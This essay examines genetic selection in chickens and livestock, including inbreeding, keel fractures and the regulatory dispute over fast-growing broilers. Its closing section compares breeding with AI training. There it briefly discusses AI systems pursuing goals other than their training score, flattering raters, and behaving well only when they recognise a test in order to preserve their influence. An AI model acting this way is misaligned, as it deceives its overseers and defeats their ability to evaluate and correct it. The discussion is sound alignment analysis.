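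Average inbreeding in North American Holsteins rose from 12% among animals born in 2011 to 15% among those born in 2016, or 0.6 percentage points a year, according to *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection*. Neeteson and colleagues report that commercial poultry programmes aim to keep the increase below 1% per generation, but a limit per generation allows more inbreeding per year as generations get shorter. With a 28-week generation, it would allow nearly 2% a year.

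Breeders can limit inbreeding directly by controlling how many offspring each parent contributes. In *Application of optimal contribution selection, trait distribution management, and group selection* (2026), Wolc, Kinghorn and colleagues tested this on data from a White Leghorn line with 18 traits. Inbreeding was already low, and they could not reduce it much further without a significant loss of genetic gain. However, letting the number of mates per bird vary increased the gain from one round of selection by 5 to 24%.

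### Faster side effects

The correlated response in a neglected trait also has accuracy in its formula, and per year it has the generation interval too:

yearly CR₂ = i × accuracy₁ × r_g × σ_A2 / L

Doubling the speed of selection for weight therefore doubles the speed at which the resulting lameness increases. The harm per kilogram gained stays the same, but people have less time to notice it. Broiler stock takes four years to reach farms. In that time, a company on a 56-week cycle would select about four more generations, and one on a 28-week cycle about seven.

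*Potential negative effects of genomic selection* (Misztal and Lourenco, 2024) argues that this is already happening. Farmers used to compensate for weaker animals with better feed, housing and medicine, but those improvements have not sped up along with selection. Their slides list informal industry reports of poorer survival in sows, worse feet and legs in beef cattle, and more deaths among dairy calves. These reports are weak evidence because nobody has published the rates or ruled out other causes.

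Misztal and Lourenco have better evidence that genetic parameters change. In one pig population, the heritability of growth halved within a few years of genomic selection, and its unfavourable correlation with a fitness trait became 50% stronger. They also cite a case of 150,000 broilers in which the initial heritability of growth was 0.30 and their own estimate was 0.14, which the company found to be correct. An index that still used the old values would be prone to the slippage that Dickerson named, and fitness could decline. Gowane and colleagues simulated a similar decline in fitness, but they built the worsening correlation into the simulation to test a method of detecting it, so their result does not show that such declines occur.

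Misztal and Lourenco's paper conflicts less with García-Ruiz's findings than the titles suggest. They agree that genomic selection can improve a fitness trait that farmers record widely, and they see less risk in dairy cattle than in pigs and chickens. By their count, breeders have about one fertility record for every production record in cattle, one for every 15 in pigs and one for every 200 in layers. In a pig example with 1,000 sows per generation, growth improved by 0.65 standard deviations per generation and the number of stillborn piglets by 0.02. Another problem is that companies often have no DNA from animals that die young, so the reference population contains mainly survivors.

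### Broken keel bones

The keel is the ridge of the breastbone to which a bird's flight muscles attach. In most modern laying flocks, many hens break it. Sallam, Göransson and colleagues (2025), in *Genetics of digital phenotypes of keel bone in layer chickens*, dissected 1,006 hens from a Swedish farm at the end of lay and found fractures in 85%. *Radiographic examination of keel bone damage in living laying hens* reports X-ray rates of 35% at 35 weeks of age and 62% at 72 weeks. It also cites a British survey that found rates of 36% in furnished cages and 86% in a free-range system with high perches.

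Collisions with perches probably cause some keel fractures, but egg production matters too. A hen draws on her bones for some of the calcium in her eggshells. She starts laying at about 18 weeks, but her keel does not finish turning from cartilage to bone until 32 to 40 weeks. In *Early Onset of Laying and Bumblefoot Favor Keel Bone Fractures*, Gebhardt-Henrich and Fröhlich (2015) followed 80 hens and found that those with broken keels had laid their first egg earlier. *The Role of Egg Production in the Etiology of Keel Bone Damage* reports that hens with experimentally suppressed laying had an 80% lower risk of fracture than untreated hens.

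Wolc's genomic line began laying four days sooner. If early laying causes keel fractures, the line may have become slightly more prone to them, but nobody examined its keels. High output does not fully explain fractures, since *Beyond productivity* reports them in 69% of the hens examined from the Ixworth, a traditional British breed that farmers keep for both meat and eggs.

Breeders could easily miss the problem. Fractures are less common in conventional cages than in aviaries, so a company that kept its pure lines in cages would have seen fewer of them than its customers did. Breeders can reliably feel a keel fracture in a live hen only after a large lump of healing bone has formed, and dissection requires a dead hen. *Efficiency of genomic selection in an established commercial layer breeding program* describes a broad breeding goal, with three test environments, that includes eggshell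 strength but no measure of the hen's bones.

X-rays make it possible to record fractures in live birds. For *Genetic analysis of keel bone fractures in laying hens*, Duenk, Bovenhuis and colleagues (2025) X-rayed 1,060 crossbred hens in an aviary at 30 weeks, and a trained rater scored each image from 0 to 10 for the amount of fractured bone. The team estimated heritability at 0.08 for the raw score and 0.22 on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of a few severely fractured keels. They knew of no earlier published estimate. One of the chromosome regions they linked to fractures lies close to regions that other researchers had linked to egg production and age at first egg. Selection for early laying may therefore have increased fractures, although neighbouring regions need not contain the same gene.

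Scoring thousands of X-rays by eye would take too long for a breeding company. Sallam and colleagues trained a neural network to find the keel in each image, then used software to measure its shape. The most useful measurement was the area of the hollow on the side facing the hen's organs, which was larger in keels with few or no fractures. This area had a heritability of 0.39 and a genetic correlation of −0.57 with the number of fractures counted after dissection, which had a heritability of 0.30. By the formula for correlated response, selecting on this area would reduce fractures about 65% as fast (0.62 × 0.57 / 0.55) as selecting on the dissection counts at the same intensity, and the candidates would not have to be killed.

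That estimate comes from hens more than 70 weeks old. Fractures can change the shape of a keel, so the hollow may be a poorer guide in young hens without fractures. The hollow also has a genetic correlation of −0.54 with pelvis size, so selection for sounder keels could produce hens with narrower pelvises unless breeders watch for this. Each study covered only about a thousand hens. Wolc and colleagues used a far larger reference population, for traits that are mostly more heritable. Breeders will need many more X-rays before they can predict a chick's risk of keel fracture from her DNA.

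## The dispute over fast-growing breeds, 2012–2026

Critics of the broiler companies doubt that adding health traits to the index can help a bird whose main problem is its fast growth. They want a limit on growth rate, and over the past decade or so retailers, scientific advisers and some governments have moved toward one.

### The breeders' case

Breeders say selection can already improve growth and health together. Neeteson and colleagues describe the genetic correlations of weight and breast yield with faults such as lameness, weak hearts and early death as mild to moderate, ranging from −0.2 to 0.33. In Aviagen's records, average weight and health have both improved since 2005.

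Slower breeds also need more feed. The company sells both kinds and gives these figures for birds weighing 2.5 kilograms:

| Breed | Growth per day | Age at 2.5 kg | Feed per kg of bird | Breast yield | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross 308 | 66 g | 38 days | 1.53 kg | 25.3% | 3.5% |
| Ranger Classic | 49 g | 51 days | 1.80 kg | 22.3% | 1.9% |
| Rambler Ranger | 33 g | 76 days | 2.15 kg | 18.1% | 1.5% |

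Replacing the Ross 308 with the Rambler Ranger would undo about 30 years of progress in feed efficiency. Neeteson and colleagues estimate that the less efficient breeds have a 30 to 40% higher environmental impact, but about two more birds in every hundred survive.

Danish farmers raise about 70 million fast-growing chickens a year, to a weight of about two kilograms, according to B.T.'s *Bred skare af partier vil forbyde turbokyllinger* (2026). If they raised Ranger Classics instead, they would need roughly 38,000 more tonnes of feed a year. Growing that feed would take about 8,000 hectares, by Aviagen's conversion.

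Researchers outside the company have reached a similar figure. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* calculates that a bird bred to reach 2.2 kilograms at 56 days would need 27% more feed energy than today's fast-growing birds. It also finds little left to gain from faster growth. Even at the apparent biological limit, birds would reach slaughter weight only 1.2 days sooner and use 8% less feed energy.

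### The critics' case

Critics can accept all of Aviagen's trends and still object, because the trends show only that broilers are healthier than their recent ancestors, which were in poor health. Humane Society International, a campaign group, says conventional strains still have significant welfare problems despite the companies' broader breeding goals.

The advocacy group Animal Law Europe argues in *A Lifetime of Suffering* that fast growth itself harms chickens. It says that muscle grows faster than the legs, heart and lungs can support, so the birds suffer for most of their lives. The group also counts the hunger of the parent birds as a harm of fast growth. Riber and Wurtz (2024) reviewed the research in *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* and found that faster-growing chickens walk worse, have more leg, skin and heart disorders, cope less well with heat and die more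 often.

Trust is also a problem, because the companies choose the weights in the index, decide which traits to record, and publish the trends. An outsider can't check whether they left something out.

The comparison of a 30 to 40% cost with two points of survival is also less favourable to fast growth than it looks. The two-point gain is for the Rambler Ranger, the slowest-growing bird in the table. The Ranger Classic gains 1.6 points with 18% more feed per kilogram. It also lives two weeks longer than the Ross 308, so overall survival understates the difference in daily risk. On an average day, a Ross 308 is about two and a half times as likely to die as a Ranger Classic. Survival also leaves out most of what the critics care about, since a lame bird usually lives long enough for the farmer to sell it.

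### Comparing breeds in the same place

*Slow-growing broilers are healthier and express more behavioural indicators of positive welfare* (Rayner, Newberry and colleagues, 2020) compared two slow-growing breeds with a widely used fast-growing one at similar slaughter weights. A single commercial farm raised about 200,000 chicks for the study, in four houses over four production cycles. The farmer had put straw bales in every house for the birds to climb on. In the table, birds with a gait score of 3 or worse count as lame.

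| | Slow breed A, 30 kg/m² | Slow breed B, 30 kg/m² | Slow breed B, 34 kg/m² | Fast breed C, 34 kg/m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per day | 44 g | 47 g | 47 g | 58 g |
| Deaths | 2.1% | 3.2% | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| Lame birds | 0.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 16.3% |
| Hock burn | 12% | 13% | 18% | 27% |
| Bales in use near slaughter | 93% | 91% | 84% | 0% |

The last two columns are the fairest to compare because their planned crowding was the same. The fast-growing birds were also less likely to play when a person walking through the house opened up space. Crowding made little difference to breed B, at least between 30 and 34 kilograms per square metre.

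The design has weaknesses. The fast birds ate a different feed and had their nights split in two, as their breeding company specified. The observer could see which breed she was scoring. Deaths in breed A would have been 4.0% if the researchers had not excluded a cycle with heavy early losses. The fast breed's death rate of 6.2% is also unusually high, since half of the conventional Dutch flocks described below lost 2.6% or less. The gap in deaths on this farm was probably larger than usual, but the difference in lameness is too large to dismiss.

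Researchers at the University of Guelph in Canada compared many more strains in small pens. *In pursuit of a better broiler* (Santos, Widowski and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,216 birds from two conventional and twelve slower-growing strains. The researchers tested leg strength by standing birds in four centimetres of warm water and timing how long the birds took to lie down. They also put a low barrier between the feed and the water and counted how often birds crossed it.

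At about six weeks of age, conventional birds crossed the barrier 5.2 times in five hours, and the slowest-growing strains crossed it 11.1 times. But the conventional birds were more than a kilogram heavier. When the researchers tested birds shortly before they were due to reach 2.1 kilograms, the conventional strains stood in the water as long as the slowest-growing strains and longer than the fastest of the slower-growing strains. But near 3.2 kilograms, the conventional strains lay down sooner than the slowest-growing strains at a similar weight. Santos and colleagues conclude that body weight and growth rate both affect leg strength.

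The slower birds in the Guelph trial did not do better on the water test, although Humane Society International describes them as consistently better off. Farmers might avoid some leg weakness by slaughtering fast-growing birds at a lighter weight, but Rayner and colleagues found 16% of fast birds lame at only two kilograms. The two trials used different tests, feeds and flock sizes, so they don't establish a safe weight.

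The Guelph team also looked at muscle, feet and organs. Stephanie Torrey, one of the researchers, blamed "the combination of high breast yield and fast rate of growth", according to The Poultry Site's *Raising slower-growing broilers could improve welfare* (2021). Poultry World's *Fast growth and high breast yield linked to poor welfare* notes that the team did the work for the Global Animal Partnership, a welfare certification body. Both sides of the dispute therefore rely on some research done by or for organizations with an interest in the answer.

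*Slow and steady wins the race* (Dixon, 2020) may provide the best evidence for the breeders. Dixon raised 400 birds from each of three fast-growing breeds, one per major company, and 400 of the slower-growing Hubbard JA757 in pens. The slower breed had low mortality and few birds culled for lameness, but so did one of the fast breeds. If that result is repeatable, a company can breed a fast-growing bird that survives about as well as a slow one, and its rivals have not done so. Dixon labelled the fast breeds only FA, FB and FC, so a farmer could not use the result to choose between them.

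Behaviour seems to follow growth more closely. *Effects of strain and stocking density on leg health* compares the Ross 308 with four slower strains and finds that the share of inactive birds rises by about half a percentage point for each extra gram of daily growth. Ross 308s were less than half as likely to be standing as birds of any other strain. *A comparison of fast growing broiler chickens with a slower-growing breed type*, which used commercial farms, found only minor differences in general behaviour between the Ross 308 and the Hubbard Redbro. The Redbros had better legs, fewer deaths and fewer downgraded carcasses, but took 5.5 days longer to reach a somewhat lower weight.

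### Thirteen thousand Dutch flocks

The largest comparison, *Differences and variation in welfare performance of broiler flocks* (de Jong, Bos and colleagues, 2022), covers 13,508 flocks that Dutch slaughterhouses received in 2017 and 2018. It scores each flock from 0 to 100 on each of eight measures. Five describe the birds: deaths, footpad sores, hock burn, breast irritation and scratches. The other three describe what the farmer provided, such as space and straw bales. The last two rows of the table use only the five bird measures, so the best possible score is 500.

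| | Conventional | Dutch Retail Broiler | Better Life, one star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per day | over 60 g | at most 50 g | at most 45 g |
| Maximum crowding | 42 kg/m² | 38 kg/m² | 25 kg/m² |
| Median deaths | 2.6% | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| Median hock burn | 9.0% | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| Median score | 331 | 371 | 396 |
| Middle 80% of flocks | 245–418 | 292–427 | 320–450 |

The three systems look quite distinct when compared on all eight measures, but they overlap a great deal when compared only on the birds' own condition. Neeteson and colleagues take this as proof that management matters, and say that conventional birds can do as well as Better Life birds or better.

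Some conventional flocks certainly beat the median Better Life flock, about one in six if the scores have a roughly bell-shaped distribution. But the slower systems still had better medians, and the worst conventional flocks did far worse than the worst Better Life ones. Switching improves a farmer's odds of a better score but doesn't guarantee one. Better Life farms also varied less, which may mean that slower-growing birds tolerate mistakes better, or that careful farmers are more likely to join the scheme.

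Breeders fairly object that the full score gives a system points for meeting its own requirements, whether or not the birds benefit. But removing those points leaves out behaviour, and the slaughterhouses had no data on walking. Rayner and colleagues found some of the largest differences in those two areas. The Dutch data also cannot isolate the effect of breed, because the slower-growing birds had more room and more to do.

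### Fifty grams a day

In 2023, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU, recommended that broilers grow no more than 50 grams a day. *Methodological guidance for the development of animal welfare mandates* reports that the European Commission had asked EFSA about the welfare of fast-growing chickens in barns. According to *Welfare of broilers on farm*, the limit would allow the birds to stay healthier and more active. EFSA also advised farmers to keep no more than 11 kilograms of chicken per square metre, about a quarter of what EU law allows, and to choose breeds whose parent birds don't need their feed rationed.

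The advice isn't binding, but it proposes a limit instead of a trade-off. In an index, enough feed saved can make up for some lameness, and the breeder decides how much. Under a limit, no saving justifies a bird that grows 66 grams a day. Anyone who knows a flock's age and weight at slaughter can check its growth, whereas breeders keep the weightings in their breeding goals private. If a limit binds every company, it also solves the problem that none can afford to be the first to give up growth.

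Dutch retailers had already begun moving their fresh chicken to slower-growing breeds in 2014, under a scheme called Chicken of Tomorrow. This was also the name of the American contest that started the race for faster growth in the 1940s. Since 2023 the retailers have committed to the Better Life standard for all fresh chicken. *The impact of changing toward higher welfare broiler production systems* notes that some of them also want to cut greenhouse gas emissions from broilers by 15%. Slower-growing birds make this harder because they eat more.

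Elsewhere, campaigners have asked food companies to sign the Better Chicken Commitment, which requires more space and breeds with better welfare outcomes. Rayner and colleagues put slow-growing birds at about 11% of British production in 2020. American companies have promised welfare improvements, but *Effects of genetic strain, stocking density, and age on broiler behavior* reports that these do not yet include changing breeds.

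A growth limit is a proxy for welfare, and breeders or farmers could meet it without helping the birds much. A farmer could keep a fast breed under 50 grams a day by underfeeding it. A breeder could hold growth at 49 grams and go on selecting for breast meat, which the Guelph researchers consider part of the problem. A relative limit can also loosen over time. *Animal-based welfare indicators of 4 slow-growing broiler genotypes* (Louton, Keppler and colleagues, 2019) cites a German rule that counts a breed as slow if it grows at most 80% as fast as the top strains, so the limit rises whenever those strains get faster.

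### The English rule on genotype

Since 2007, paragraph 29 of England's farm animal regulations has allowed farmers to keep an animal only if it is reasonable to expect, from its genotype or phenotype, that they can do so "without any detrimental effect" on its health or welfare. The Humane League, a campaign group, took the government to court over how this applies to fast-growing chickens and lost in the Court of Appeal in 2024.

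In *Bred to suffer*, Bowles (2026), a solicitor acting for the Humane League, nevertheless calls the court's reading of the law a significant victory. By her account, the judges distinguished problems that better housing or care can solve from problems inherent in the breed. Under this reading, keeping a breed is illegal if its characteristics cause harm that no improvement in conditions can prevent, and profit is no defence. The court said the paragraph "unequivocally prioritises health and welfare over commercial benefit". The judges also made clear that local authorities are responsible for prosecutions. Her firm has since asked five of them to investigate farms where birds seemed to have leg and heart disorders even though conditions were broadly acceptable.

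Proving that a particular breed fails the test could be hard, and no authority has to accept that it does. A farmer could point to the Dutch flocks and argue that good management prevents most of the harm. The Humane League could reply that even well-run farms have some birds whose legs or hearts fail because of their genes. Read literally, "any detrimental effect" might also rule out slow-growing breeds, since a few of those birds go lame too. A court would have to decide how much harm is too much, because the paragraph sets no limit.

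### Denmark moves toward a ban

Danish politicians are considering a ban on the breed itself. In 2024 parliament rejected a proposal to outlaw the production, sale and import of the Ross 308, partly because the government at the time preferred an EU solution. In October 2026 the broadcaster TV 2 showed hidden-camera footage from a barn in northern Jutland. The farmer was giving the birds three hours of darkness a day instead of the required six to make them eat more, according to B.T.'s *Minister vil arbejde for forbud mod turbokyllinger i Danmark* (2026).

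Within days, parties from the left to the Conservatives and Liberal Alliance supported a ban, according to *Minister bakker op* (Frølich, 2026). On 28 October Christian Rabjerg Madsen, the minister for nature and animal welfare, said he would work for a national ban. By 3 November the government was also calling for an EU-wide ban, according to *Denmark pushes for an EU ban on 'turbo chickens'* (Bryant, 2026). "They simply grow too fast for their bodies to keep up," the minister said. He acknowledged unresolved legal and financial questions, *"Turbo chickens" could be banned in Denmark* (IceNews, 2026) reports.

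The scandal was about illegal lighting schedules, and a breeder could fairly say that the remedy is to enforce the lighting law. The minister answers that the welfare problems are widespread. Lighting and genetics also interact, because a farmer gains more from extra hours of feeding when the birds have the genes to turn the feed into weight.

A ban on one named breed would be easy to get around, because the same company's Ross 708 grows only two grams a day more slowly than the Ross 308. Imports are a bigger problem. If Denmark bans only production, shops can import the same chicken, and Danish farmers lose sales without any bird being better off. ATL's *Dansk minister vill förbjuda snabbväxande kycklingar* says that the Ross 308 accounts for about 99% of production in neighbouring Sweden. An EU ban would deal with imports from other member states, but it could take years.

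Norway has announced a phase-out of fast-growing breeds by the end of 2027. Danish shops have been changing without a law requiring it, but at very different speeds. According to a campaign group's count reported by B.T., fast-growing birds make up two thirds of the chickens sold by the Salling group's chains and 15% of those sold at Rema 1000.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about measurable facts. The Dutch slaughterhouse records already include each flock's breed, so a public body could publish deaths, sores and rejected carcasses by breed every year. EFSA has recommended that European countries score most of these the same way. The records don't cover walking and activity, but cameras in the barns might be able to measure them. The published figures would have to give the breeds' real names, which the trial by Rayner and colleagues left out because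 of commercial secrecy.

Better farmers may choose slower-growing breeds, so for a fair comparison some farms would have to raise both kinds in neighbouring houses, with the same space, light and straw. Researchers should compare the birds at the same weight as well as the same age, since the Guelph results changed so much between the two. An independent station could raise each year's commercial birds beside an unselected flock to find out whether a trend comes from breeding or from better farming. Neeteson and colleagues mention that Aviagen keeps control lines that it stopped developing in the 1970s or 1990s.

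Results like these could show that the breeders are right about some fast breeds and wrong about others. They would also show how much extra feed it takes to prevent a case of lameness, though not whether preventing it is worth that much feed. If switching from the Ross 308 to the Ranger Classic reduced lameness as much as switching from breed C to breed B did in the trial by Rayner and colleagues, 13 fewer birds in every hundred would be lame. Each bird would eat about 0.7 kilograms more feed, so preventing one case of lameness would take about five kilograms. If the true reduction were only a quarter as large, it would take about 21 kilograms.

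## Comparing breeding with AI training, 2007–2026

Writers on AI were drawing lessons from chicken breeding by 2007, years before developers trained chatbots on people's ratings. Some treated chicken breeding as a warning, while others found grounds for cautious hope in it.

### The Purdue hens as a warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, retold the Purdue experiment in *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* (2007). He argued that breeders who pick the hen that lays the most eggs may be picking the most dominant hen, which got ahead by pecking the others. He compared the hens with traders at Enron, an energy company that fired the lowest-rated 10% of its staff each year and gave the top performers huge raises. A blog he quotes suggests that traders improved their numbers by cheating and by gaming their colleagues, while the company as a whole did worse. Yudkowsky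 concluded that the results of selection depend on exactly how it is set up, and that it is not a general force for improvement.

The Purdue hens fit this point less well than he suggests, because the company that bred the commercial line had tested each hen alone, where it could not gain by pecking another.

One commenter objected that Enron simply had a bad incentive scheme, which evolutionary theory doesn't help explain. That seems right, because a trader, unlike a hen, knows how the company scores him and can work out how to raise the score without doing the job.

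Another commenter pointed out that the researchers had designed the chicken experiment to produce the effect, and that few farm animals live in such tiny cages. The commenter added that breeders of cows, apples and wheat mostly ignore how individuals affect one another, yet simple selection still raises yields every year. The point about design is fair, since Muir deliberately let the harm occur. Yields have also risen. Laying hens now produce around 300 eggs a year, compared with 200 in the 1960s, according to Works in Progress' *Notes on Progress*. But yield is the trait that breeders scored, so these gains are good evidence that selection improves scored traits and poor evidence about other traits. Over the same decades, dairy cows became less fertile, which competition between cage-mates can't explain.

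### Breeding as a more hopeful comparison

Yudkowsky has more often compared AI training with natural selection. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, yet people use contraception. By analogy, an AI system trained on a score may pursue something else once its circumstances change. He and Nate Soares made this argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

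In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called natural selection a weak analogy for AI training, because people can deliberately shape AI training. He thinks animal breeding is a better analogy and leads to a "much more tentative conclusion". He expects that humans bred to be friendly and corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, would quite likely stay that way across the range of behaviour seen in people today. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only far beyond current human abilities.

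In Christiano's example, breeders select for friendliness itself, whereas early broiler breeders selected for weight and hoped the birds' other traits would keep up. If Christiano's breeders selected only for intelligence, its genetic correlation with friendliness would determine how friendliness changed. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that there is probably no reward function that people would be happy to have an arbitrarily smart AI optimize as hard as possible. He also expects that companies will be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures won't force them to solve it in time. Broiler companies were in a similar position with lameness, because farmers could still sell lame birds.

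Others on the forum LessWrong have extended the comparison. A breeder chooses both the animals' surroundings and the standard of success, much as a developer chooses the training text and the reward. Nobody makes these choices in natural selection. *The Selfish Machine* describes it as a ruthlessly competitive process in which altruism and cooperation evolve only under specific conditions. A breeder can create those conditions on purpose, as Muir did by keeping or rejecting whole families. Dogs are the favourite example of success, since people bred them partly for good behaviour around humans and most breeds rarely attack anyone.

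Language models may also have an advantage over dogs. Breeders cannot give a puppy the concept of an ideal companion, but developers first train models on a vast amount of human writing, so the models acquire concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* grants that a system can understand such a concept without being motivated by it, but argues that early understanding makes the concept more likely to shape the system's motives.

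Critics of the breeding comparison reply that selection controls only what the selector can perceive. Tigers are bright orange, but their prey can barely distinguish orange from green, so the colour puts a tiger at almost no disadvantage. AI trainers also miss things, and a system can develop in any direction they fail to check. The poultry record supports this reply. Breeders who kept hens in cages saw fewer broken keels than their customers did, and processors found wooden breast after companies had added dozens of traits to their breeding goals.

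The critics also argue that animals start from a familiar body plan, which limits how strange they can become, while neural networks have no comparable starting point. Even within that limit, breeders produced bulldogs and pugs that struggle to breathe. Defenders answer that developers can supply billions of examples of the behaviour they want, and that training tends to find simple patterns that fit them. This makes the result less arbitrary than the critics imply, but the simplest pattern that fits an incomplete set of examples may still be wrong.

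Another reply is that some situations can't be tested. An AI system with real power would have options that it never had in training, and a developer can't safely give it that power to see what happens. Breeders have a milder version of this problem when they select animals at clean sites, but they can test a candidate's siblings on a farm. Christiano sees no need for a drastic jump, because developers can keep training a system as it gradually becomes more intelligent. That is a good answer to concerns about growing ability, but it is less convincing about new options, which a system could gain all at once.

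### A theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when optimizing an incomplete score must do harm. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The model has these assumptions:

- Every attribute uses up a shared, limited resource, so more of one eventually means less of another.
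- Each attribute has a minimum below which it cannot fall.
- The robot keeps improving the proxy until it gets as close as possible to the highest achievable value.

If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. This is because if one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the process would not have converged.

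The minimum might be tolerable, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which reaching it is disastrous. If moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, and the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough, total value eventually falls below any chosen level. This holds for every incomplete proxy that rewards more of each attribute it includes, and for every method of optimizing it. The first condition is plausible when each further unit of an attribute is worth less or costs more than the one before.

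Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and quality. Suppose that these both start at 2, that the site uses all the available attention, and that no attribute can fall below zero:

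| Stage | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Best point | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and total value rise together, so a designer who checked the site during that period would conclude that the proxy was good. Total value then falls, while the proxy keeps rising to the end.

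### Remedies within the model

One remedy is to forbid the robot from changing the omitted attributes. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy correctly values the attributes it includes. Kempthorne and Nordskog's restricted index does much the same for a chosen trait, but a breeder has to name that trait and record something informative about it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the set of attributes a robot would have to protect is probably large and unknown.

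The person can also revise the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This guarantees nothing if the robot may destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the score, because the only safe choice then is to switch it off immediately. The result improves if the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only as far as it needs to. The person should then include the attributes with the highest value per unit of resource in the proxy. On the website, another unit of attention is initially worth 0.25 if spent on revenue and 0.07 if spent on diversity. Once all four attributes reach 5, it is worth 0.10 on any of them, and the person should stop.

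This works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to respond, and doesn't interfere with their revisions. Combining the two remedies works even better. If the person repeatedly scores the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value, and the robot leaves the others unchanged, the process converges on the best achievable state.

Breeders also revise their scores, but often late. Aviagen began selecting against ascites about a decade after the disease appeared in broilers at low altitudes.

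### Why omitted traits in chickens can improve

In breeding, a trait left out of the score changes at a rate set by its genetic correlation with the traits in the score, so it can improve, as plumage did in Purdue's selected hens.

The difference comes from the model's assumption about shared resources. In the model, every omitted attribute uses resources that the robot could put toward the score, so lowering the attribute always lets the robot raise the score. In a chicken, worsening a trait may free nothing useful. A broiler that can't walk to the feeder stops gaining weight, so even a breeder who selects only for weight will reject the lamest birds. Up to a point, better legs allow more weight gain, which can't happen in the model.

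An omitted attribute falls because it competes with the optimized attributes for a shared resource, and the assumption that optimization runs to completion determines only how far it falls. Even if a breeder selected for weight indefinitely, a trait that neither competed with weight nor shared genes with it would change only by random drift.

Breeding fits the theorem better where traits compete for a scarce resource, as resource allocation theory proposes. Companies also brought their birds closer to the model's conditions by rationing the parents' feed or replacing natural mating in turkeys. These practices removed much of the limit that poor fertility had placed on how heavy a line could become.

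An AI designer can therefore ask whether each omitted objective competes with the score. A recommendation page has a fixed number of places, so a clickbait video displaces something else. Honesty and helpfulness in a chatbot don't obviously share a fixed resource in this way. An honest answer is often more helpful, though people rating answers may prefer flattery. For objectives like these, it seems better to start by assuming the correlation could be positive or negative than to start from the theorem.

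### Differences between a flock and a neural network

Breeders choose among the variations that already exist in a flock. Gradient training instead adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For each parameter, the training program calculates how a small change would affect the reward, then moves the parameter in the direction that increases it. Write R for the reward, T for some other property such as honesty, and η for the size of the step. For a small step of the simplest kind,

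change in T ≈ η × (∇T · ∇R)

The dot means multiplying the two slopes for each parameter and adding the results. If three parameters have slopes of 2, 1 and 0 for reward and −1, 1 and 3 for honesty, the sum is −2 + 1 + 0 = −1, so the step makes the system slightly less honest. The third parameter has the largest effect on honesty, but training on this reward doesn't change it. As with the correlated response in breeding, T can change even if nobody measures it.

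Because training can adjust every parameter of a model, it can be as precise in exploiting a gap in the score as in correcting a fault that the score measures.

Before they select, breeders estimate genetic correlations from the records of related birds, and they can usually rely on the estimates for several generations. A developer with a usable measure of honesty can also estimate the sum above before taking a step, but the parameters change with every step, so the estimate may soon be out of date. Genetic correlations change too, as Misztal and Lourenco found in pigs, but breeders have months between generations to estimate them again.

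A training run can take thousands of steps while a breeding company waits for its next chicks. People therefore have less time to notice side effects, and the interactive remedy depends on their noticing them. However, developers can save a copy of the system and go back to it, while a breeding company can go back only if it has kept the old stock.

The most important difference is that animals do not reason about how they are being selected. A lame broiler can't recognize that it is being observed and walk normally for the day, but an AI system might behave well because it recognizes a test. Christiano accepts that, beyond some level of ability, systems with very different motives would all score well in training, because scoring well helps a system preserve its influence. He also thinks researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. Beak trimming and dry litter hid faults from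 poultry breeders, but people were responsible for these practices, and breeders could reveal the faults by changing the conditions. In eighty years of chicken breeding, breeders have not had to deal with a bird that hides a fault on purpose.

### Control lines and saved models

Keeping an unselected control line is the breeders' practice that transfers most directly to AI training. Comparing the 1957 and 1978 flocks revealed a contrast that nobody working with commercial flocks would have seen in any one year. A control line also lets researchers measure traits in old stock that earlier breeders chose not to record.

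An AI developer can keep earlier versions of a system and give old and new versions the same tests, with graders who don't know which is which. Saved versions are easier to keep than a control flock of chickens, and they don't change over time, whereas a small flock drifts genetically. But an old version may fail a question about recent events because its training data is out of date rather than because of the reward used to train it.

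Relative scores, such as Aviagen's gait scores for turkeys, cannot show a trend without a baseline. Likewise, people who only compare a chatbot's current answers with one another will miss a decline that affects all of them. Including some of the old version's answers would let them detect it.

Developers often change the training data and the reward together, so comparing an old system with a new one does not show what caused a difference. To isolate the reward's effect, they can train two copies from the same starting point and change only one term of the reward, as Hy-Line did when it divided each family between two sub-lines. They still have to decide what to examine, and Hy-Line's experiment did not include an examination of the birds' keel bones.

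### Which inferences survive

Leaving an objective out of a score does not protect it, because the formulas for both breeding and gradient training show that it can change unobserved. Whether the objective gets worse depends on how it is related to the score, and finding out requires measuring it. The need to test under the conditions of use also carries over from breeding to AI training, although such a test may be impossible for a very powerful AI system.

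Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies only when the omitted objectives compete with the score for a shared resource and optimization runs to completion, so it does not show that present training methods drive every omitted objective to its minimum. How fast traits changed in chickens is no guide to AI, because that speed depended on heritabilities, genetic correlations and generation lengths, which neural networks don't have.

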